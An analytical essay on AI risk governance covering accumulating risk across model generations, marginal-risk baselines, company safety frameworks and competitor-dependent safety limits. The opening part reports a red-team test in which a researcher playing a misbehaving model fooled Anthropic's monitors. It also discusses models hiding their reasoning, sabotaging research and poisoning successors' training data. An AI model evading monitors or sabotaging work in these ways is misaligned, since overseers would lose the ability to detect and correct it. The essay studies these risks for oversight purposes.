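Earlier models are good evidence about a new one only if they could have shown the same problem. A model that would sabotage research if it could get away with it, but can't, may leave the same record as one with no such tendency. The records would differ only once a model became capable enough to succeed. In the August report, Anthropic says its assessment is limited by the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

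A test of Anthropic's monitoring shows how this could happen. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI model. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. A future model that could plan such an attack without writing down its reasoning would not face the same obstacle, so the good record of current models would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

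Anthropic's argument also depends on this obstacle. In its August report, Anthropic claims that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that monitors can't read. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic accepts many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

The size of a jump in capability can be hard to judge. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress. Anthropic says that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but that this jump is smaller. Model 2 is ahead by about a month of progress on a general index of capabilities. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A company that looked only at the general index might treat Model 2 as a minor update, although the research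 test is more relevant to whether a model could sabotage research.

Flaws can also pass from one model to the next. Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned model might poison its successors' training data. Suppose each new model has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a hidden flaw that no test detects and every successor inherits. After twenty models, the chance that the latest one has such a flaw is 33 per cent, even though the developer could correctly say at every step that the new model was very unlikely to have introduced one. Assuming that flaws always persist undetected is pessimistic, because later training might remove them and each new model gives testers another chance to find them.

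### Limiting accumulated risk

A regulator or developer can limit accumulation in several ways. The table assumes an original risk of 100, a margin of 5 per cent and 24 approvals.

| Rule | Highest risk allowed | What assessors need |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the latest approved system | 322 | The latest system |
| Compare with the original system | 105 | The original system, or reliable data on it |
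| Compare with the safest system approved so far | 105 or less | Reliable estimates for every approved system |
| Compare with the latest, but require every sixth system to meet a limit of 100 | 128 | A full assessment of every sixth system |
| Compare with the latest, but cap the total increase at 10 per cent | 110 | A measure of each change that assessors can add up |

The simplest of these rules is to compare with the original. For drugs, *A victim of its own progress* (2026) recommends basing margins at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials that first established the standard drug's effect. This works only if the effect hasn't changed since those trials, the condition that mattered most in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European regulator suggests including a placebo group wherever possible, which makes that assumption unnecessary.

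AI developers can keep an old model and run it again, which is easier than recreating the conditions of an old drug trial. But old tests lose their value. The questions may have leaked into newer models' training data, or become so easy that every model passes. The old model may also lack the ability that creates a new danger. For example, a 2023 chatbot that couldn't operate a computer is of little use as a baseline for how safely an agent will use one.

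Developers can also judge a new model against a fixed description of a dangerous ability rather than an old model, but they may change the description. In August 2026, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the weapons threshold became narrower, and expects any leading company to revise or sidestep a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

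Periodic re-approval does not depend on comparison with an old system, but it requires assessors to judge the new system's risk directly. Comparisons are popular largely because direct judgment is difficult. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report covering all its models every three to six months. Such a report reassesses risk from scratch only to the extent that its evidence doesn't come from earlier models. A regulator that wanted full re-approval could ask whether the report's conclusion would still hold without evidence from earlier models.

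A cap on accumulated change needs accurate measurements at every step, because their errors accumulate too. If each comparison has a standard error of 4 percentage points and the errors are independent, the sum of 24 comparisons has a standard error of about 20 points, which is too large to enforce a cap of 10 per cent. If assessors can still compare the newest system directly with the original, that single comparison is more accurate than the sum of all the steps.

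For frontier models, it makes sense to require a new assessment after a large change in ability as well as after a set time. Anthropic moved toward this in its pilot risk report on Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its conclusions also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope. To stop small increases in ability from adding up, a developer should measure that scope from the last model it assessed in full, not from the last one it released. It should also measure the abilities most relevant to the danger in question, since a general index can show a month's worth of progress when a test of research skill shows a much larger gain.

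## Marginal risk in decisions to release AI models

A company that compares a new model only with its own earlier ones leaves out what people can already get elsewhere. If a rival's free model already shows beginners how to break into a certain kind of server, a second model that shows them the same thing may do little extra harm. Developers and policymakers therefore try to estimate a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what a stated baseline already makes possible:

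marginal risk = R(world with the new model) − R(baseline world)

A company that releases any model whose marginal risk is at most δ is applying a relative standard. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in risk as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The dispute over open models

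The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them or see what people do with them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Some researchers warned that criminals would use open models for scams, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others replied that much of the dangerous information was already online.

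*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an early policy brief that suggested judging open models against closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this suggestion into six steps. One of their examples is software that automatically finds security flaws in other software:

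1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or governments could use an open model to find flaws to exploit.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Attackers need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers also had automated tools long before language models, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations use several layers of protection, run the same tools on their own code and pay outsiders to report flaws.
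4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in automating this work with open models. They also doubted that closed models would prevent it, because a developer can't easily tell an attacker from a programmer who is checking their own code.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer to test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
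6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. It also assumes that more capable models won't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the same steps gave a very different result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image generators let non-experts produce them easily once somebody had adapted a model to depict a particular person. Users could remove the safeguards, and there were already documented victims.

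Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. But a lack of evidence that a model adds risk isn't evidence that it adds none. When the evidence is thin, the release decision depends on whether the developer has to show that the marginal risk is low or critics have to show that it is high.

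In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. Its report on open-weight models considered their marginal risks and benefits compared with closed models and other existing technologies, partly to avoid restricting open models more severely than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act on it.

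This was a defensible response to uncertainty, but nobody can recall an open model if the evidence arrives after its release. The six steps also don't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for unforeseen dangers.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Open models soon became part of what was already available, so a developer assessing a new model had to decide whether to include them in its baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety frameworks were inconsistent about which baseline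 they used.

Suppose that inexperienced attackers using 2023 technology carry out 10 serious cyberattacks a year, and that companies may release a model if it adds at most 2 attacks a year. The table shows six releases.

| Model released | Attacks a year afterwards | Increase over the latest models | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 17 | 2 | 7 |
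| E | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| F | 19 | 0 | 9 |

Every model passes when its developer compares it with the latest models, but only A passes against the 2023 baseline. Risk can accumulate this way under any moving baseline, but in this case several companies contribute to it and none is responsible for the total.

Either baseline can mislead when applied to model F. If attackers can already use E just as easily, blocking F prevents no attacks, so a pre-AI comparison that attributes nine extra attacks to F exaggerates the effect of releasing it. But a post-AI comparison puts F's marginal risk at zero even though AI has nearly doubled the number of attacks. The post-AI figure is the better guide to what one release will change. People still need the pre-AI figure to decide whether the total risk is tolerable, because it measures how much risk AI has added altogether.

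The increases over the latest models add up to nine, so in principle anyone who recorded them could work out the total. But every company would have to publish its estimate, measure the same harm and include increases too small for its tests to detect. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

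Adding up marginal risks fails completely if each developer treats all the others' systems as part of the baseline. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the website LessWrong, objects that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. In its example, three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and a 10 per cent chance of making it safe enough that it doesn't. The first superintelligence built determines whether everyone survives.

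On these figures, the chance of catastrophe is about 89 per cent. If one developer dropped out, it would still be about 86 per cent, so each developer could say that its marginal risk was only 3 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to 9 points, although the catastrophe could not happen if all three dropped out. Counted in order, the first developer adds 72 points, the second 14 and the third 3, for a total of 89. A developer that assumes the others will go ahead anyway is counting itself third, and all three can do this.

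Estimating risk against a pre-AI baseline takes more work than comparing two models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides an attack into stages and estimates each stage for attackers without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement. It then repeats the estimate for attackers who have a model. For example, if an attack has three stages with success rates of 50, 20 and 10 per cent without a model, an attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A model that raises the last rate to 30 per cent raises the overall rate to 3 per cent, so its marginal risk is 2 percentage points per attempt.

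Some dangers, such as people losing control of advanced AI, do not exist without advanced AI. Their marginal risk over a pre-AI baseline is therefore the whole risk. A baseline that includes existing AI systems would subtract the risk from those systems, even though a second uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe of its own.

### The industry's case against a fixed baseline

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, discussed this choice in a 2025 report on risk thresholds. The report contrasts "static historical standards", which developers set at one date and never adjust, with assessments of the risk a model adds to what is already possible. It warns that marginal assessments can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases add up although none crosses a company's threshold. An irresponsible developer could also shift the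 baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

The Forum also gives three arguments against a fixed baseline. A developer that keeps to one could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. Developers might be unable to keep to one for long without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

The arguments about competition concern what one company can do alone without losing ground to its competitors. They support having governments impose a fixed baseline on every company at least as strongly as they support abandoning it. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in flexible standards, although this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

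The argument about changing threats is stronger, because it would apply even if every company followed the same rule. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain biological attack was 1 in 1,000 in 2023. Cheaper laboratory equipment has since doubled it to 2 in 1,000, and a new AI model would raise it to 2.5. Using 2023 as the baseline would attribute an increase of 1.5 in 1,000 to the model, three times what it caused. An old baseline can also hide an increase. If better screening of DNA orders had instead halved the chance to 0.5 in 1,000 and the model raised it back to 1, a comparison with 2023 would show no change.

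A developer can avoid this error by comparing the model with a world that has today's laboratories and defences but no generative AI. Nobody can observe such a world, though. Testers can forbid a control group to use chatbots, but the participants may still read web pages that AI helped to write, or get AI-generated answers from a search engine. As AI spreads, the control group becomes a worse substitute for people without it, and the measured difference between the groups is likely to be too small.

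The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question. As one approach, it suggests that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. Such a commitment would discourage companies from falling behind on safety, but it would not help if the industry's general level was already too low.

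### Which baseline each company uses

Companies use baselines first to decide whether a model without safeguards has a dangerous ability, and later to decide whether the residual risk is low enough for release. The table gives the main baseline for the first decision and the role that other companies' models can play.

| Company and date of framework | Baseline for dangerous abilities | Role of other companies' models |
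|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Tools available in 2021, for help with known biological and chemical threats | Can affect which safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | A world without generative AI, for misuse | Can count towards accepting the residual risk |
| Meta, 2026 | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Serve as a reference class for tests and forecasts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The world of 2023 | Can affect which safeguards Anthropic requires |
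| Microsoft, 2025 | Tools and information currently available | Open-weight models are part of the baseline |
| Amazon, 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | May be part of the baseline |

The entry for Anthropic describes its policy in mid-2025, before the changes to its thresholds mentioned earlier.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, gives the most specific date for its baseline. A model reaches the middle of three tiers for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would have with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The lowest tier covers models that offer little advantage over public information or search engines, a baseline that changes over time. The higher tiers for cyberattacks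 mostly describe abilities without comparing them to a baseline, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

The new framework doesn't replace OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which has a section on marginal risk. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline. According to a footnote, its misuse thresholds refer to the harm a model adds to a world without generative AI. But when the company decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities of other public models and the strength of their safeguards. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to increase risk materially if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

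Under this approach, model F in the earlier example could reach the threshold for a dangerous ability, because it makes possible nine more attacks a year than there would be without AI. Google DeepMind could still release it if model E was already public and had weaker safeguards. The pre-AI baseline would ensure that the company examined the danger and considered safeguards, but it would not by itself prevent the release. The company would consider other models alongside the effectiveness of the safeguards, the scale of the release and past incidents, but the framework doesn't specify how much weight each factor has.

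Meta has moved towards a pre-AI baseline. Its framework covers only outcomes that are "net new". According to the Frontier Model Forum, in 2025 this meant outcomes that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Once a rival had released a model that made an attack possible, the attack was arguably no longer net new. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, an outcome is net new if people can't currently achieve it without general-purpose AI, so it still counts after a rival releases a model that makes it possible.

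Meta also changed the test for individual models. Williams and colleagues noted that under the 2025 version, a model reached the critical threshold only if an attack would not happen without that particular model. Under the 2026 version, a model can also reach this threshold if it could contribute substantially to an attack while Meta is still developing it. A model that could contribute substantially only after deployment reaches the high threshold, and Meta must reduce the risk before releasing it. F could meet this description even though E already exists. However, one route to the critical threshold still requires that the model "uniquely enable" an attack, which a model that duplicates a rival's abilities might not do.

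In their 2026 frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta agree more closely than in their earlier ones about how to recognise a dangerous ability. All three leave recent AI out of at least one important baseline. They agree less about how much a rival's model should count once a company has found such an ability and must decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

### The release of gpt-oss

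OpenAI used both a capability threshold and a comparison with existing open models when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Testing them with their safeguards in place would have shown little about the risk, since anyone could retrain the models. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained the larger model to make it more dangerous, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

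They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges, to make each as capable as a well-resourced attacker could. They then compared these versions with closed models and with open-weight models that people could already download.

The versions of gpt-oss that had been made more dangerous performed less well than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for both dangers. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological abilities available to the public beyond those of existing open models, but not substantially. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

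On most of the biological tests, other open models came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be more dangerous, even though they had no such training. With the same training, they would probably have done better, and the marginal risk of gpt-oss would have looked even smaller. But the researchers could test only the methods they knew in 2025. People can still download gpt-oss and combine it with better training methods or newer tools, and OpenAI can't withdraw it if this makes it more dangerous than it was in the tests.

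If OpenAI repeated the comparison in late 2026, it would also have to include the open models released since August 2025. The more capable those models are, the less gpt-oss would appear to add.

Suppose the best open model scores 30 per cent on a hacking test, and a company wants to release one that scores 60 per cent after its researchers have trained it to be as dangerous as they can. The new model would double the best available score. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 80 per cent, the company's model no longer adds anything by this measure. The same model could therefore fail the comparison before the rival's release and pass it afterwards. For a fair comparison, the researchers would also have to retrain the rival's model, since an attacker could do the same.

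A rival's release would not make it easier for a model to stay below the "High" threshold, because for biological threats OpenAI defines that threshold by the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. The 2025 decision to release gpt-oss is more convincing because the model also stayed below this threshold. If it had exceeded the threshold and OpenAI had released it only because other open models were almost as dangerous, the next developer could have used the same reasoning, with gpt-oss as part of the baseline.

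### The EU's reference models

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) allows a relative test but restricts the choice of baseline. A developer that signs the code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the model compares well with a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have completed the code's full process of risk assessment and mitigation. The developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received a report on it. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

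The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- Nothing else known about its design, behaviour, uses or safeguards is likely to make it riskier.

A developer that meets these conditions does not have to get the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires, or give outside evaluators the usual free access after release. It may also be able to skip the public summaries mentioned earlier. But it must still assess the new model and keep its risks acceptable.

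The relative test is useful because the reference model has been fully assessed. Suppose a developer accepts a risk of up to 10 on some scale, and a full assessment puts the reference model at 8. A new model that is no riskier than the reference is also within the limit, so a second full assessment would add little. Comparing the new model with a rival's unassessed model would not show this, because the rival model's own risk could be above 10. A competitor's closed model is also hard to use as the reference, since companies rarely share as much information as the test requires.

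The code makes an exception for models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025. These can serve as references without having completed the full process, as long as the developer has no reasonable grounds to think that their risks are unacceptable. The exception spared developers from reassessing all their older models, but the evidence for some references may be weaker.

As with medical devices, small increases in risk could add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. A model that has qualified for lighter requirements should therefore not become a reference until it has completed the full process.

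Google DeepMind has a similar safeguard for updates to its own models. To decide whether a new version needs another full assessment of its dangerous abilities, the company compares it with the last version that was fully assessed, rather than with the version just before it.

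## Whether a developer's safety limit should depend on its competitors

A dangerous model from a rival can make a new model's marginal risk look small. It can also lead a developer to change its own safety limit, by accepting weaker safeguards or more risk than it would if every company were careful. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. What matters is the total risk from all developers' AI systems, not the part that comes from one company.
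2. If other developers go ahead without strong safeguards, one company's restraint barely lowers the total.
3. A company that holds back alone falls behind, and loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence other companies and governments.
4. A company's limit should therefore depend on what its competitors do.

Developers face a collective action problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers held back, but a developer that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage and achieves little.

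### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic used this argument to justify rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks below acceptable levels. This was an absolute standard in form, although Anthropic never defined "acceptable" with a number.

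Anthropic's restrictions had an exception from the start. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, trace how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that the risk Anthropic added would be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

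Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that this exception was in a footnote and that many people took the document as a binding promise to pause.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements. It cited a RAND report that concluded that the highest level of protection against theft of a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

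The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but many of the stronger ones it had planned for more capable models are now only recommendations. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because it would now default to the weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones.

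### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits Anthropic to do more in three situations that depend on competitors' behaviour. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

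| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
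| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promise to wait while it is in the lead ends when it loses the lead. If it were six months ahead and needed a year to make its safety argument, it would be committed to waiting about six months.

None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards, which is the case the collective action argument is about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

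In such a race, Anthropic relies on disclosure and internal approval. It must admit in its regular Risk Reports if it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also cover four subjects:

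- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how this comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits would come from keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

A Risk Report normally needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the commitments. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose board members, must also approve the report. The trust's approval is a real check, but the document doesn't define "a major role", so people who want to go ahead could describe the role as minor.

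Anthropic does not appear to have relied on this argument in a Risk Report so far. In version 3.4 it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In August it rated the risk from misalignment as low, and the special procedure applies only when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Before then, according to Fortune (2025), it had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In its revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI allows for the possibility that another developer releases a model with a "High" or "Critical" dangerous ability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then reduce the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, on four conditions:

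- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer has done.
- It judges that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the reduction.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

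OpenAI's exception handles uncertainty more cautiously than Anthropic's commitments do. OpenAI has to keep its own safeguards if it can't find out how well a competitor protects its model, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation. However, Anthropic requires more explanation than OpenAI does, as well as approval from its board and trust.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without meeting the four conditions. In its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. A competitor's model could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

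### Checking what a competitor has done

Williams and colleagues argue that a company can rarely establish that the conditions for these exceptions are met. It must judge correctly that the competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If it had an 80 per cent chance of being right on each point, and the errors were independent, it would be right on all three only about half the time.

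Even a company's own models can be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had complete access to the model but had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger safeguards. A company judging a competitor's model may have only the test results that the competitor chose to publish, and these may come from different tests. The competitor may also keep some safeguards secret for security reasons, and others may not be visible in the model's behaviour.

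A company can benefit from making these mistakes. If it overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates that competitor's safeguards, it has an excuse to spend less on its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could strengthen this bias.

Companies could reduce the problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Open-weight models are even easier to test, so the argument for responding to a competitor is easiest to check when the competitor has published its weights. It is hardest to check when two companies with closed models suspect each other of neglecting safety.

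### Whether the total stays the same

Suppose a company knows for certain that a competitor's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues identify three other things that must be true for the company to lower its own safeguards without increasing misuse.

A competitor's riskier model makes a developer's safeguards redundant only if bad actors already know about that model. Suppose 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack, but only 30 know that the competitor's model will provide it. The other 70 try a better-known chatbot, and its safeguards stop them. If the chatbot's developer removes those safeguards because the same help is available elsewhere, the number of criminals who get help rises from 30 to 100.

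Bad actors must also be able to switch easily. Running an open-weight model may require expensive computers and some technical skill, whereas anyone can use a chatbot through a website.

Finally, attackers must gain nothing by combining the two models, and Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold. One model might be better at finding security flaws and the other at writing the code to exploit them, so an attacker with access to both could do more damage than with either alone.

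The total harm from accidents grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a competitor's chatbot gives fatal health advice to one user in a million each year. With 100 million users, it causes 100 deaths a year. If a company with 400 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, the total rises to 500, and the competitor's earlier decision does nothing to reduce it. Some harms from AI systems that escape human control could also add up. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent, and if both escaped, they might share code or strategies.

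The claim that a developer's restraint barely lowers total harm is therefore most convincing for misuse of a popular, capable open-weight model that criminals already use, and much weaker for harm to a company's own users.

### Three developers and one catastrophe

The claim is also plausible when any one of several developers could cause the same catastrophe, as in the earlier example of three developers racing to build superintelligence. Each has an independent 80 per cent chance of building it and a 10 per cent chance of aligning it, or making it safe, and the first one built decides the outcome. With n developers,

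chance of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

For a developer that must decide alone, the table supports the collective action argument. If the developer withdraws, it gives up its research, income and influence, but lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 2.88 percentage points.

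Withdrawing could even increase the risk if the developer is more careful than the others. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of aligning its system, while the other two still have 10 per cent, and all three are equally likely to finish first. The chance of catastrophe is then about 76 per cent if it takes part and 86 per cent if it doesn't. Taking part would lower the risk as long as its chance of aligning its system was above about 19 per cent.

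But the total risk is intolerable in every row of the table. A marginal risk of 2.88 percentage points is small only compared with 89 per cent. In a world of 8 billion people, it amounts to about 230 million expected deaths. Each developer may also believe that it is more careful than the others. If they all went ahead believing they had a 50 per cent chance of aligning their systems, when the true figure was 10 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 89 per cent.

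The example also assumes that nobody reacts to a withdrawal. If one developer left and the other two used the reduced pressure to raise their chances of alignment from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77 per cent, almost as low as if the careful developer had stayed. A withdrawal could also lower the remaining developers' chances of alignment if they saw an opportunity and hurried.

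The example supports staying in the race but not weakening safeguards, because the argument for staying depends on the developer being safer than its competitors. If the careful developer cut its safety work to match theirs, its chance of alignment would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 76 to 89 per cent.

The risk that the last developer adds depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it. If each of three developers had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3 per cent, and one withdrawal would remove about a third of it. But if the three used such similar methods that they would all succeed or all fail, the chance of catastrophe would be the same whether one developer took part or three, and each could correctly say that its marginal risk was zero.

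Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a developer could be responsible for a disaster even if its restraint would not have prevented it.

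### One defector

When competitors' safeguards affect a company's safety limit, the least careful company can weaken the limits of all the others. Suppose five companies each block 99 per cent of attempts to misuse their models, and one then weakens its safeguards and blocks only 50 per cent. Blocking 51 per cent would satisfy OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer. If the other four companies moved to 51 per cent, the share of misuse attempts that succeed with their models would rise from 1 to 49 per cent. If the first company then dropped to 20 per cent, the others could lower their safeguards again.

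OpenAI's other conditions might prevent this, because such a large reduction would probably increase the overall risk. But that safeguard depends on an estimate of total risk, which is very hard to make. The requirement to stay ahead of the least careful company gives little protection on its own.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They acknowledge that scientists sometimes reason this way about dangerous viruses, arguing that another laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves.

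A developer that is careful when its competitors are not may also lose less than the argument assumes. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that a company with strong safeguards will be better prepared for regulation.

A safety limit that depends on competitors can raise standards rather than fall with the worst of them. Two of Anthropic's commitments do this. One is to adopt better safeguards when a competitor shows that they are affordable. The other is to match competitors once all of them have strong safeguards, which also gives each competitor a reason to prove that it is careful. The second commitment fails if one important competitor can't or won't prove this, because Anthropic's promise to wait then doesn't take effect, even if the evidence about every other company is strong.

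### Admitting that the promise would not hold

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to pause or meet requirements it considered unachievable, so it had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not. He also thinks companies can't predict the future well enough to choose good binding commitments years in advance.

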